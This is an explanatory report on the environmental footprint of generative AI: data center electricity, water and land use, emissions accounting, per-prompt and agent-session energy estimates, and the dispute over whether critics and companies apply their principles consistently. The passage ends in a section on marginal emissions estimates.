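# The Environmental Case Against Generative AI and the Charge of Inconsistency

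## What AI uses and what the dispute is about

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, video or computer code in response to a request. It runs in data centers, large industrial buildings full of computers that use electricity, water and land and need a steady supply of new equipment. OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of 2022 set off a boom in data center construction and an argument about the environment. Critics say generative AI uses too much electricity and water and emits too much carbon. Defenders respond that the figures are often wrong or small, and that many critics accept other things with larger environmental footprints. Critics make a similar charge of inconsistency against companies and governments that promised to cut emissions and now build or promote data centers.

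### What happens in a data center

A data center is a building full of servers, the computers that store data and run software, along with storage drives, network equipment, cooling machinery and backup power. When someone types a question into a chatbot, servers in one of these buildings run the AI model and send back the answer over the internet. Data centers also handle email, video and company records, so AI accounts for only part of their energy use. *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, cites a 2024 industry estimate that AI's share was 10 to 20 percent. That share is growing. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), reports that electricity use rose 50 percent in AI-focused data centers in 2025, compared with 17 percent in data centers as a whole.

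AI work consists of training and inference. Training produces a model by processing huge quantities of text or images on chips and adjusting the model's internal numbers until its output improves. Inference runs the finished model to answer a request. A training run uses energy only until it ends, though the amount can be large. Inference continues for as long as people use the model, so its total energy use depends on how many requests arrive and how much computation each one takes. Training and inference also load the hardware differently. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) assumes in its main scenario for 2030 that servers work at 80 percent of their computing capability during training and 20 percent during inference.

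An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, so one request can trigger hundreds of model calls. The IEA estimates that video generation, long reasoning and agent tasks can use up to hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

### Electricity

Power is the rate at which equipment draws electricity, in watts. Energy is the amount it draws over time, in watt-hours (Wh). A 10-watt bulb that burns for an hour uses 10 Wh. A thousand watt-hours make a kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on household bills, and a trillion make a terawatt-hour (TWh), the unit used for whole countries. In one experiment described by the Congressional Research Service, a machine with eight AI chips drew a median of 7.92 kilowatts while training a model and used 62 kWh in eight hours, about what an average US household uses in two days. A data center that draws 100 megawatts (100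 million watts) all year uses close to 0.9 TWh, as much as about 80,000 households. The IEA estimates that the world's data centers used 485 TWh in 2025.

Part of this electricity never reaches a computer. Servers use about 60 percent of the electricity in a modern data center, according to IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, and cooling uses from 7 percent at an efficient large site to over 30 percent at a less efficient company facility. This overhead is usually measured by power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data center's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. At a PUE of 2.0, cooling and power distribution use as much electricity as the computers do. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* reports an average PUE of 1.09 for the company's own data centers in 2025. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) puts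 the industry average at 1.52, or 1.36 when larger sites are given more weight.

Rules of thumb can lag behind these numbers. Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt (2026) write in *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* that roughly half of a data center's electricity goes to computing equipment, which would mean a PUE of about 2, well above either average. PUE also measures only the building's overhead, so a site can have an excellent PUE and still use as much electricity as a city.

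Most data centers buy electricity from the local utility and receive the same mix of coal, gas, nuclear and renewable power as everyone else on the grid. An owner can also sign a power purchase agreement with a particular plant, such as a wind farm. Lawson and colleagues explain that the plant then delivers its electricity to the grid, and the data center draws from the grid in a separate transaction. Owners can also build a power plant, often gas-fired, next to the data center. Data centers commonly keep diesel generators for blackouts.

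### Counting emissions

Companies report their greenhouse gas emissions under rules from the GHG Protocol, a partnership of businesses, governments and nongovernmental organizations. The rules sort emissions into three scopes: those from the fuel a company burns, those from the electricity it buys, and those from its suppliers and customers. The protocol's *Scope 2 Guidance* calls for two figures for electricity: a location-based figure, which uses the average emissions of the local grid, and a market-based figure, which takes into account the clean-energy contracts the company has bought.

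The 2025 figures for Alphabet, Google's parent company, show how much the choice matters. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* gives them for the whole company in metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that expresses other gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.

| Category | What it covers | Alphabet, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 | Own fuel and leaks: generators, gas heating, vehicles, refrigerants | 86,100 |
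| Scope 2, location-based | Purchased energy, mainly electricity, at grid-average emissions | 15,148,700 |
| Scope 2, market-based | The same energy after clean-energy contracts | 2,815,000 |
| Scope 3 | Suppliers and customers: server manufacture, construction, travel | 15,946,000 |

The same electricity thus counts as 15.1 million tons of emissions under the location-based method and 2.8 million under the market-based method. The market-based figure is well above zero even though Alphabet reports that it procured 100 percent of its electricity from renewable sources. That percentage compares a year's purchases with a year's consumption worldwide, while the GHG Protocol accepts a contract only if it comes from the same market as the consumption. Contracts reduce Alphabet's location-based figure by 93 percent in North America but by 16 percent in the Asia Pacific region.

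### Water

Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves as heat, and evaporating water removes heat efficiently. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the common arrangement. Water picks up heat from the data center and flows to a cooling tower, where some of it evaporates and carries the heat into the air. The rest recirculates, usually three to ten times, until minerals build up and the operator has to discharge the water. Fresh water replaces both losses.

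Withdrawal is all the water an operator takes from a source, and consumption is the part that does not return, mostly because it evaporates. Alphabet withdrew 14.7 billion gallons in 2025 and discharged 3.8 billion, so it consumed 10.9 billion. The gap is far wider at power plants, since many pass river water through once and put it back. Li and colleagues give US averages of 43.8 liters withdrawn and 3.1 liters consumed per kWh. Anyone comparing companies has to check which quantity each one reports. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a comparison of the twenty largest operators, includes some figures for withdrawal, some for consumption and some with no stated basis.

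Direct water use is cooling at the data center, and indirect use is the water consumed in generating the center's electricity. Li and colleagues estimate both for the training of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, assuming it took place in an average Microsoft data center in the United States. The servers used an estimated 1.287 million kWh, and cooling evaporated 0.55 liters on site for each kWh, or about 700,000 liters in all. For indirect use, Li and colleagues multiply the server energy by a PUE of 1.17, because the cooling equipment also runs on electricity, and then by 3.14 liters per kWh at the power plants. This gives 4.7 million liters, which brings the total for direct and indirect use to 5.4 million. Both 700,000 and 5.4 million liters are correct figures for the training's water consumption, depending on whether indirect use is counted.

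The split between on-site and off-site water use varies by data center. For a 100-megawatt US data center, the Congressional Research Service cites an estimate of 2 million liters of water a day, of which 725,000 evaporate on site. Operators can avoid direct water use with air-cooled chillers. These need more electricity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026), so they may increase water use or emissions at a power plant. Google gives this trade-off as its reason for still cooling with water in some places.

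### Land and materials

According to the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy's *Data Drain*, some of the largest data centers now under construction will cover hundreds of acres with steel, concrete and pavement, and they also need corridors for new transmission lines. A project in Box Elder County, Utah, spans 40,000 acres.

AI equipment has an environmental footprint before it is used. Its metals have to be mined, and chip factories use large amounts of ultrapure water. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists this water use as less studied than the water used for cooling or electricity generation, and Li and colleagues left it out of their GPT-3 estimate because they had no public data. More than half of Alphabet's Scope 3 emissions are in a category that consists mostly of servers and buildings. Smith and colleagues assume that AI chips have a working life of five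 years, after which they become electronic waste unless they are reused.

### The parties

Over a hundred civil society organizations, including Friends of the Earth US and Amnesty International, signed *Within Bounds*, Green Screen Coalition's joint statement for the international AI Action Summit. They want data centers to run without fossil fuels and technology companies to pay for renewable plants that would not otherwise exist. They also ask governments to cap data centers' energy demand or temporarily ban the building of new ones. Some campaigners come from earlier campaigns. Axios' *Data center backlash echoes fossil fuel politics* (2026) reports that Jane Kleeb, who helped lead Nebraska's resistance to the Keystone XL oil pipeline, is now active against AI data centers.

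Residents near planned sites only partly overlap with these groups. In June 2026 the environmental news outlet Grist reported that more than 800 groups in 49 US states were opposing some 1,500 planned data centers. Their grievances include electricity bills, water, noise, lost land, tax breaks and distrust of technology companies. In Box Elder County, where Donald Trump won nearly 80 percent of the vote in 2024, the objectors are largely rural conservatives who worry about the shrinking Great Salt Lake and the project's tax breaks. The word "critics" therefore covers people with quite different principles.

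Researchers produce the estimates that others argue over. Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, co-authored the GPT-3 water estimate, and Alex de Vries, founder of the consultancy Digiconomist, estimates AI's electricity use. Companies release little information about their data centers and models, so both have worked from indirect evidence, such as the number of AI servers that the chip company Nvidia produces. In Science News' *Generative AI is an energy hog*, David Patterson, an engineer at Google, said that he did not understand the science behind such estimates and could imagine an accurate answer only if a company like his cooperated closely.

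Some commentators think the alarm is exaggerated. *Data Centers*, a page by the US campaign group Taxpayers Protection Alliance, features writers at the magazine *Reason* who compare data centers' water use with that of almond farms and golf courses. *The Hypocrisy of the Data Center Backlash*, a 2026 post on a personal blog, shares this view but grants that some of the concerns are legitimate and that companies should have to minimize their footprint.

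AI companies include model developers, such as OpenAI, and firms that also own data centers on a vast scale, such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Five technology companies together made over $400 billion in capital investments in 2025, and the IEA notes that they now spend more than the world invests in oil and gas production. The companies usually defend themselves by citing efficiency and clean-energy purchases. Google signed agreements for more than 12 gigawatts of clean energy in 2025, but it acknowledges that it is building AI infrastructure faster than the grid is decarbonizing.

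Governments are divided over data centers. The US federal government promotes them and helps find power for them. The Department of Energy's online guide for the industry, *Powering America's AI Future*, lists a $1 billion federal loan toward restarting a closed nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In June 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas urged state lawmakers to regulate data center development aggressively, and voters in Monterey Park, California, permanently banned data centers from their city.

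### The two charges

Inconsistency means applying a principle to one case but not to another that is alike in every respect relevant under the principle. Hypocrisy means blaming others by a standard that one does not apply to oneself. Both differ from *tu quoque* (Latin for "you too"), which means answering a criticism by pointing to the critic's own conduct. Such an answer does not settle whether the criticism is true.

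The charge of inconsistency is that critics reject AI because of its environmental footprint but accept or support other large construction. Housing, railways, factories, power lines and solar farms all take land and materials, and building them causes emissions. According to this argument, if a footprint is reason enough to stop a data center, it should count against these projects too, so a critic who accepts them must either have another reason for disliking AI or be using the environmental one selectively. Some critics openly object to data centers while supporting other construction. *Within Bounds* asks for limits on data centers, but also for wholly new renewable plants and for priority to electric heating and transport. *Data Centers are Radicalizing People Against Clean Energy*, a blog post hostile to data centers, complains that their promoters breed distrust of "genuinely beneficial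 housing, transportation, and energy projects".

The charge against companies and governments is that they profess climate goals while expanding data centers. Apple, Google and Meta aim to reach net-zero emissions by 2030 and Amazon by 2040, which means removing as much carbon from the atmosphere as they emit. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that Google's electricity use, water use and emissions all reached record levels in 2025. Researchers at the NewClimate Institute, a nonprofit, speak of a "climate strategy crisis" in the industry, and one of them, Thomas Day, said in The Star's *AI data-centre boom could destroy Big Tech's net-zero plans* (2025) that the companies seem to have lost their way. Critics accuse governments of justifying investment in AI as a tool for sustainability while the new data centers keep coal plants open and add gas plants.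 *Within Bounds* argues that burning more fossil fuel to power data centers would violate international commitments to limit global warming.

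## Energy and carbon per prompt and per agent session

Arguments about AI's footprint often start from a single chatbot prompt. Published figures for the electricity used by one prompt range from a fraction of a watt-hour to several watt-hours, and figures for a session with a coding agent reach hundreds of watt-hours. Most of this variation comes from what the estimators count and what the user asks the model to do.

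### How an estimate is built

Chatbots read and write text in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. A model writes its reply one token at a time, so the energy behind a short question depends mostly on the length of the reply and on how many tokens a server produces with the electricity it draws. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, turn this into a formula. In its basic form it is:

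energy per prompt = PUE × server power × (tokens in the reply ÷ tokens per second)

The part in parentheses is the server time the reply takes up, in seconds. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips can draw up to 10.2 kilowatts, and Oviedo and colleagues assume that a busy one draws about 70 percent of that, or 7.1 kilowatts. If it produces 2,300 tokens per second, a 300-token reply takes up 0.13 seconds of server time and uses 0.26 Wh. At a PUE of 1.2, cooling and power distribution bring the total to 0.31 Wh.

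The 2,300 tokens per second is the server's total output across many users' prompts, which it processes at the same time. Engineers call this batching. Testing a model on one prompt at a time leaves most of the server's capacity unused and gives a much higher energy use per prompt. For Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model that anyone can download, the public benchmark AI Energy Score measured the equivalent of about 1 Wh per prompt without batching. Oviedo and colleagues estimate 0.09 Wh for the same model on a busy commercial server.

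*How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, reaches a similar estimate by counting arithmetic operations. Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chat model, uses 100 billion of its internal numbers for each token and performs two operations with each. A 500-token reply then takes 100 trillion operations. An H100 chip could in theory do this in a tenth of a second, but Epoch AI assumed that chips serving a chatbot reach only 10 percent of their peak speed, so the reply takes one second. Including its share of the power used by the server and the building, the chip draws about 1,050 watts, so the reply uses about 0.3 Wh.

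Several of these inputs are guesses. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size. If the chips reached 5 percent of their peak instead of 10, the estimate would double. Epoch AI says other defensible assumptions give estimates from 0.1 to 4 Wh.

### What a chat prompt uses

Google could replace the guesses with meter readings. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, added up the electricity used by the machines that serve Google's Gemini chatbot and divided it by the number of prompts. David Patterson, the Google engineer who doubted that outsiders could produce an accurate figure, is one of the authors. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh:

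| Part of the system | Wh per median prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory in the same servers | 0.06 |
| Idle machines kept ready for surges and failures | 0.02 |
| Cooling and power distribution | 0.02 |

Google's figure of 0.24 Wh covers only text prompts, not images or video. It leaves out training, data storage, the outside networks that carry the prompt, and the user's device. If Google had counted only the chips, and only in its most efficient data centers, the figure would have been 0.10 Wh.

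The median of 0.24 Wh per Gemini prompt is the average for a single model. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind Gemini, ranked the models by that average, and reported the figure for the model that served the middle prompt. They avoided an overall average because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy. That is reasonable if the aim is to describe a typical prompt, but multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts does not give Gemini's total. A simulation by Oviedo and colleagues indicates the size of the error. Its median is 0.31 Wh, but a billion prompts a day use 0.73 million kWh, or 0.73 Wh each, because long replies raise the average and networks and spare capacity add another 31 percent.

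OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh. He gave no method and did not say what the number includes. His figure is close to the other estimates, but Elsworth and colleagues point out that nobody can properly compare it with them.

Oviedo and colleagues (*Joule*, 2026) sampled 10,000 combinations of reply length, server power and PUE for three downloadable models with more than 200 billion parameters. Half the results fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh per prompt. They repeated the exercise for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. The median reply was 5,000 tokens instead of 300, and the median energy was 3.91 Wh, about 13 times as much. If one prompt in ten goes to a reasoning model, total energy use more than doubles.

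The same study found that several well-known public estimates were 4 to 20 times too high. One is the figure of about 3 Wh per ChatGPT query published by Alex de Vries of Digiconomist in 2023. Epoch AI traces most of the excess to an assumption that a typical query has 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output. Other estimates came from tests or calculations without batching. The finding applies to short text prompts on large commercial systems, so it does not prove that AI's energy use in general is 4 to 20 times lower than reported.

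All the authors are Microsoft employees, so the company has an interest in the result, but outside evidence supports it. ML.ENERGY, a benchmark that imitates a busy commercial server, measured 0.21 Wh per prompt for the chips alone on Llama 3.1 405B, while Oviedo and colleagues estimate 0.39 Wh for the whole server plus building overhead. Measurement and calculation by people with different employers therefore support a value near 0.3 Wh for a short text exchange in 2025. That value may soon be out of date, since Google says the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in the year before its measurement, while longer reasoning increases energy use.

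### What an agent session uses

A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code takes an instruction, reads files, writes code, runs it, checks the result and tries again. After each step, the software sends the model the whole conversation so far, including every file and test result the agent has collected. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that coding tasks done this way use, on average, about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat with several rounds.

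Energy rises by a smaller factor because most of the tokens are repeats. The provider caches the results of its earlier processing, and the model looks them up instead of computing them again. Looking up a cached token takes less energy than processing a new one, but no AI company has published how much less. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) found that, for agents run on local hardware, counting every repeated token as new would overstate energy use about 17-fold.

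Simon Couch, a software developer, made one of the first careful estimates of a real user's consumption in *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (2026). The estimate, which Couch calls "napkin math", starts from Epoch AI's figure of 40 Wh for a prompt with 100,000 input tokens. Anthropic charges five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens, and Couch assumed the same ratio for energy, which gave 390 Wh per million input tokens and 1,950 Wh per million output tokens. Cached tokens cost a tenth of the input price, so Couch assigned them a tenth of the energy, 39 Wh per million. Couch then applied these rates to personal usage logs and estimated 41 Wh for the median session, equal to 138 typical chat prompts, and 1,300 Wh for the median day.

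In the summer of 2026, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, who works for the payments company Stripe, estimated the energy used by his own Claude Code sessions. *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published by The Climate Brink, covers eight weeks in which he typed 1,138 prompts. These set off more than 14,000 model calls and used 3.2 billion tokens, of which 96 percent were read from the cache and 0.4 percent were text and code the model wrote. His best estimate for the eight weeks is 170 kWh, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh.

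| | Couch | Hausfather |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls in the median session | 24 | Over 100 |
| Tokens in the median session | 592,000 | About 10 million |
| Energy of the median session | 41 Wh | 600 Wh (250 to 1,200) |
| Energy per million tokens in that session | About 70 Wh | About 60 Wh |
| Energy per day | 1.3 kWh (median) | 3.0 kWh (average; 1.2 to 5.9) |

The two session figures differ by a factor of almost 15, almost entirely because the sessions differed in size. The energy per token is nearly the same. Hausfather was running large data analyses in which the main agent handed work to several others, and such a session can take a whole day. Couch ran two or three smaller sessions at the same time. Their daily energy use differs by a factor of only a little over two. Sessions have no standard length, so a figure for energy per session means little without a token count.

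The close match per token is weaker evidence than it looks, because both authors used Anthropic's price for cached tokens as a guide to how much energy those tokens use, and prices also reflect business strategy. Hausfather got the range by trying different ratios, with a cached token using from 1 to 25 percent as much energy as a new input token, and two other published conversion methods.

*Re-Reading Is Not Free*, a later study by Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), suggests that even this range is too narrow. They collected ten weeks of one engineer's Claude Code use, almost a billion tokens, 95 percent of which came from the cache, and ran the record through two estimators. EcoLogits, a widely used tool, bases its estimate on the tokens the model writes and the time it takes, ignoring the length of the input, and gave about 10 kWh. Their own estimator adds the energy the chips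 use to read the stored conversation each time they produce a new token, and gave about 250 kWh, with a range of 105 to 585. Over a working year, the engineer's use would come to 43 kWh by EcoLogits and 1,070 kWh by their estimator.

Neither estimator has been checked against metered electricity for conversations this long. Vartziotis and colleagues calibrated theirs on short requests and say its results are at or near the high end of what is plausible. EcoLogits errs in the other direction because it doesn't count the re-reading that makes up most of an agent's tokens. Hausfather's mix of tokens was almost identical to the engineer's, so at the same rates per token, the 170 kWh would be about 32 kWh by EcoLogits and about 800 kWh by the newer estimator. The token count is solid, but the energy could be several times higher or lower.

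Energy use also depends on how people work with an agent. Vartziotis and colleagues calculate that starting every task in a new conversation would have cut their estimate by at most about 60 percent, because the agent would have had less text to reprocess. They also estimate that Anthropic's largest models use about ten times as much energy as its smallest for the same tokens.

Per-prompt figures stop being useful under these conditions. Hausfather's energy use averages about 150 Wh per typed prompt, but one prompt might fix a typing error and another might start hours of work. (Fast Company Middle East's *How much energy does agentic AI actually use?* printed the figure as 150 kilowatt-hours, which is a thousand times too high.) Mytton, in *Energy use of AI inference*, proposes measuring energy per completed task instead. This would at least allow a comparison with other ways of doing the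 same job, though someone would have to decide what counts as the same job and include the energy used by failed attempts.

### Video

Video takes far more computation than text because the model has to generate every frame. In *Measured from the feed*, Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) estimate that each AI-generated video in 2026 uses about 100 Wh, roughly as much as 300 short text prompts. The chips use 24.4 Wh to generate the clip. The rest goes to idle time, server and building overhead, training and storage, so a figure for generation alone would leave out three quarters of the total.

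To estimate total energy use for the year, Coignion and colleagues needed the number of videos as well as the energy each one used. They recorded the public feed of Sora, OpenAI's video service, for 54 days before it closed, monitored a counter on the website of another service, HeyGen, and added the numbers that six other companies had disclosed. Their median estimate for the year is 7.2 billion videos and 724 million kWh, with emissions of 124,300 tons, or about 17 grams per video.

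The study bases its energy per clip on one published figure for a commercial model, which it uses to represent the whole industry. Its count of videos depends heavily on one disclosure by the makers of Grok Imagine, which accounts for over half of the observed total. In the study's main scenario, longer and higher-resolution clips raise the energy of generating one video from 24.4 Wh to 214 Wh by 2030, even with better chips and software. If length and resolution stay the same, the energy per video falls to about 10 Wh.

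### Adding a share of training

The chat and agent estimates so far leave out training. To include it, an estimator divides the training energy by the number of users, prompts or tokens the model will serve. Epoch AI estimates that training a model like GPT-4o takes 20 to 25 megawatts for about three months, or roughly 49 million kWh. ChatGPT had 300 million users at the time, sending a billion messages a day. Split among those users, the training energy is about 0.16 kWh each, as much as 540 prompts use. If GPT-4o had handled all the messages for the nine months it had then been available, training would add 0.18 Wh to each message, on top of 0.3 Wh for running the model. The training energy per message would keep falling as people continued to use the model.

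The 49 million kWh covers only the final training run. Developers also use energy on experiments, tests of settings and versions they abandon. In *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) used the full logs of Moshi, a speech model built by the French laboratory Kyutai, and found that the final runs took less than 4 percent of the computing. Moshi was unusually novel, but even for the more conventional text model inside it, total development took 6.5 times as much computing as the final run. With that multiple, the training energy attributed to each GPT-4o message would rise from 0.18 to about 1.2 Wh, four times the energy of answering it. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the multiple applies to GPT-4o, and some of the experiments behind one model also help develop the next.

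The number of tokens a model will serve over its lifetime is also a trade secret. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper from the company Watershed, works through the example of a business that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model. Training makes up between 32 and 56 percent of the emissions from that use, depending on the assumed lifetime volume. The paper recommends that developers report training emissions on a separate line until there is an agreed way to divide them.

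Whether to include training depends on the question. Someone estimating what one more prompt adds can leave it out, since the training has already happened, but an estimate of a fair share of the industry's footprint has to include it, because companies train models expecting people to use them.

### From energy to carbon

Researchers estimate carbon emissions by multiplying the energy used by the electricity supply's emissions per kWh. The studies above put the US average at 341 to 384 grams per kWh, depending on the year and on whether they count emissions from building power plants and supplying fuel. At about 370 grams per kWh, Google's 0.24 Wh comes to 0.09 grams of carbon dioxide, but Google reports 0.03 grams.

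The carbon estimate for a prompt depends on whether the accounting is market-based or location-based. Elsworth and colleagues used a market-based factor of 94 grams per kWh, which credits Google for its clean-energy contracts, and got 0.023 grams per prompt for electricity. They then added 0.010 grams, mainly for manufacturing the hardware. With Google's location-based factor for the same year, 345 grams per kWh, the electricity alone comes to 0.083 grams.

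Location makes an even larger difference. Vartziotis and colleagues use 35 grams per kWh for Sweden and 589 for Poland, so the same agent session would emit about 17 times as much on the Polish grid. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* assumes 640 grams per kWh for a data center with its own gas-fired plant. Users cannot choose which figure applies, and they usually cannot find out, because providers do not say where they process a given request.

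Average grid emissions also reflect the existing mix of power plants. Further growth in data centers can cause higher emissions per kilowatt-hour than the average if utilities build gas plants to supply it, or lower emissions if they build wind or solar. Most published per-prompt figures do not account for this difference.

### Two users over a year

One hypothetical user sends a chatbot 20 text prompts a day at 0.3 Wh each, and another uses coding agents as heavily as Hausfather, at 3.0 kWh a day. The comparison is with the average US household, which uses about 10,500 kWh a year.

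| | Chat user | Agent user |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity per day | 6 Wh | 3,000 Wh |
| Electricity per year | About 2 kWh | About 1,100 kWh |
| Compared with a US household | 0.02 percent | 10 percent |
| Carbon dioxide per year at 370 g per kWh | 0.8 kg | About 400 kg |

A chat user's personal AI use remains a negligible part of their footprint under almost any correction to the estimate. Adding 1.2 Wh per prompt for training and development raises annual use to 11 kWh. If every prompt went to a reasoning model at 3.91 Wh, annual use would be 29 kWh, still below 0.3 percent of the household's electricity. A critic who tells this person that giving up ChatGPT would noticeably reduce their emissions is wrong, though the critic may have other good reasons to oppose a data center.

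That defense doesn't apply to agent use. Hausfather's 1,138 prompts used an estimated 170 kWh over eight weeks, whereas at chat rates they would have used about 0.3 kWh. Google's figure of 0.24 Wh is for a chat prompt and doesn't describe a day of work with agents. Couch accepts that ordinary chatbot use is trivial, but compares a day of coding with agents to running an extra refrigerator and says that use on this scale would give one pause.

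It is also easy to be too alarmed by the agent user's personal emissions. Hausfather puts a year of this use at about 370 kg, roughly 2 percent of an average American's greenhouse gas emissions. That is slightly below the table's figure because Hausfather uses a lower grid figure. Energy use per token is also uncertain here. With the two estimators that Vartziotis and colleagues compared, the year's use could be as low as 200 kWh or as high as 5,200 kWh, which is half of a household's annual electricity. Even the low figure is about a hundred times the chat user's total.

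Much agent use is also paid work. Under the GHG Protocol, emissions from AI services that a company buys count toward its Scope 3 total, so a programmer's sessions belong in the employer's emissions accounts at least as much as in a tally of personal habits. Couch, Hausfather and the engineer in the ten-week study all use agents for software or data analysis, and Hausfather expects that his use is far above the typical user's. Their logs can be used to estimate how much electricity one heavy user can account for, but not how many such users there are.

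## Total electricity and emissions of AI data centers

Researchers estimate AI's worldwide electricity use by counting the servers that manufacturers ship or the data centers that companies build, and working out how much power they draw. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), which publishes the best-known totals, data centers use a small share of the world's electricity, but their use is growing several times faster than total electricity use.

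### Electricity use in 2025 and 2030

In its April report *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, the IEA (2026) expects data centers to use about twice as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025. The world totals in the table come from another IEA report, *Electricity 2026*.

| | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| All data centers | 485 TWh | 950 TWh |
| AI-focused data centers | About 150 TWh | 465 TWh |
| World electricity use | 28,200 TWh | 33,600 TWh |
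| Data centers' share of world use | 1.7 percent | About 3 percent |

The IEA expects AI-focused sites to more than triple their electricity use to 465 TWh, which implies about 150 TWh in 2025. They would therefore account for about two thirds of the expected growth in total data center use.

Data centers used 17 percent more electricity in 2025, while total world use rose only 3 percent, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The IEA's forecast that data center use will grow from 485 to 950 TWh implies growth of about 14 percent a year, slightly slower than in 2025. The IEA attributes the slowdown to shortages. A transformer takes two to three years to arrive, a gas turbine can take about five, and a grid connection takes five to ten years in many places. Memory makers can supply enough chips for at most about 25 gigawatts (GW, a billion watts) of AI servers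 a year through 2027.

The 950 TWh is the middle of several cases. In the IEA's Lift-Off case, people adopt AI faster and suppliers clear the shortages. In the Headwinds case, AI earns too little to justify the investment, and local opposition and power shortages delay construction. The IEA thinks the shortages make a much higher total unlikely before 2030 but possible afterward. It doesn't simply add up announced projects, because many will never be built. In January 2026 the Texas grid operator had requests from large users, mostly data centers, for over 230 GW of connections, compared with the state's record peak demand of 85 GW.

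Data centers use a small share of the world's electricity, as defenders of AI say, but a very large share of the local supply in places where they cluster, such as Virginia. In some of these states and metropolitan areas, the share is as high as 20 to 30 percent. The IEA expects annual electricity use in the United States to grow by more than 420 TWh by 2030, with data centers accounting for about half of the increase.

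The IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, offers a check on the April forecast. Evans (2026), in *IEA: "Largest energy shock in history" is "turbocharging" electrification*, reports that the outlook's main scenarios changed little from the previous year's. According to 智通财经's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), an article from a Chinese financial news service, the outlook projects about $4 trillion of investment in data centers by 2030, close to the $3.9 trillion in the April report. Fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 GW, roughly Britain's peak demand. Running at full power all year, they would use 438 TWh, close to the 465 TWh that the April report forecasts for all AI-focused sites in 2030. Data centers do not run at full power all year, but other AI sites will add to the total, so the forecast looks attainable if developers finish these projects. The article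 includes no new TWh total for 2030, so this support for the April forecast is indirect.

### Separating AI from other computing

Electricity meters in data centers don't separate AI work from other work such as email and video, so the IEA bases its estimate on chips. AI models run mostly on accelerators, specialized chips that do many calculations at once. The IEA uses industry figures for past and expected shipments of servers with these chips to estimate how much electricity the servers use, and it counts a data center as AI-focused if it has large numbers of these servers. In the central forecast, annual accelerator shipments grow by a factor of 2.2 between 2025 and 2030.

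In *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) began by compiling a list of 9,946 data centers from company announcements, permits, grid records and other public evidence. They found direct evidence of AI use at 181 of their candidate sites. They then trained a statistical model to identify features these sites share, such as high power capacity, densely packed servers and liquid cooling, and used the resulting rules to find more AI sites. They counted borderline sites only in part, weighting each by how often it still qualified when they varied the evidence.

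Xie and colleagues estimate that AI sites used 57 TWh in 2024 and will use about 250 TWh in 2030, a little over half the IEA's figure. Their estimate is probably lower partly because their list of sites relies on public evidence, so it misses sites whose owners disclose little and projects not yet announced. But it also includes some electricity that does not go to AI, because the sites they count may run other software too.

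Neither total measures generative AI alone, because accelerators also run older kinds of AI, such as the systems that rank search results and recommend videos. The IEA shows that chatbots alone account for little of the total. Ten billion queries a day, about four times ChatGPT's reported volume in mid-2025, would use 3.6 TWh a year even at a generous 1 Wh each, less than 1 percent of what data centers use. The rest of the planned capacity must be for other work, such as training, video, agents and business software, but none of the companies that published per-query figures has said how it will divide its capacity among these uses. A defender who multiplies the energy of a chat prompt by the number of prompts therefore leaves out most of the work the new data centers are being built to do.

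### How electricity becomes an emissions estimate

Most studies estimate a data center's emissions by multiplying its electricity use by the local grid's average emissions per kWh. This is a reasonable way to divide up existing emissions among electricity users, but it does not show how much lower emissions would be without the data center.

Marginal estimates are meant to measure the emissions that a new data center adds. Suppose a grid gets half its power from nuclear plants that already run at full output and half from gas plants that emit 400 grams per kWh. The average is 200 grams per kWh, but the marginal figure is 400 because only the gas plants can produce the extra power a new data center draws. Over several years, the marginal figure also depends on which plants utilities build for the new load. Nobody can observe the grid that would have existed without the data center, so a marginal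 estimate requires modeling it.

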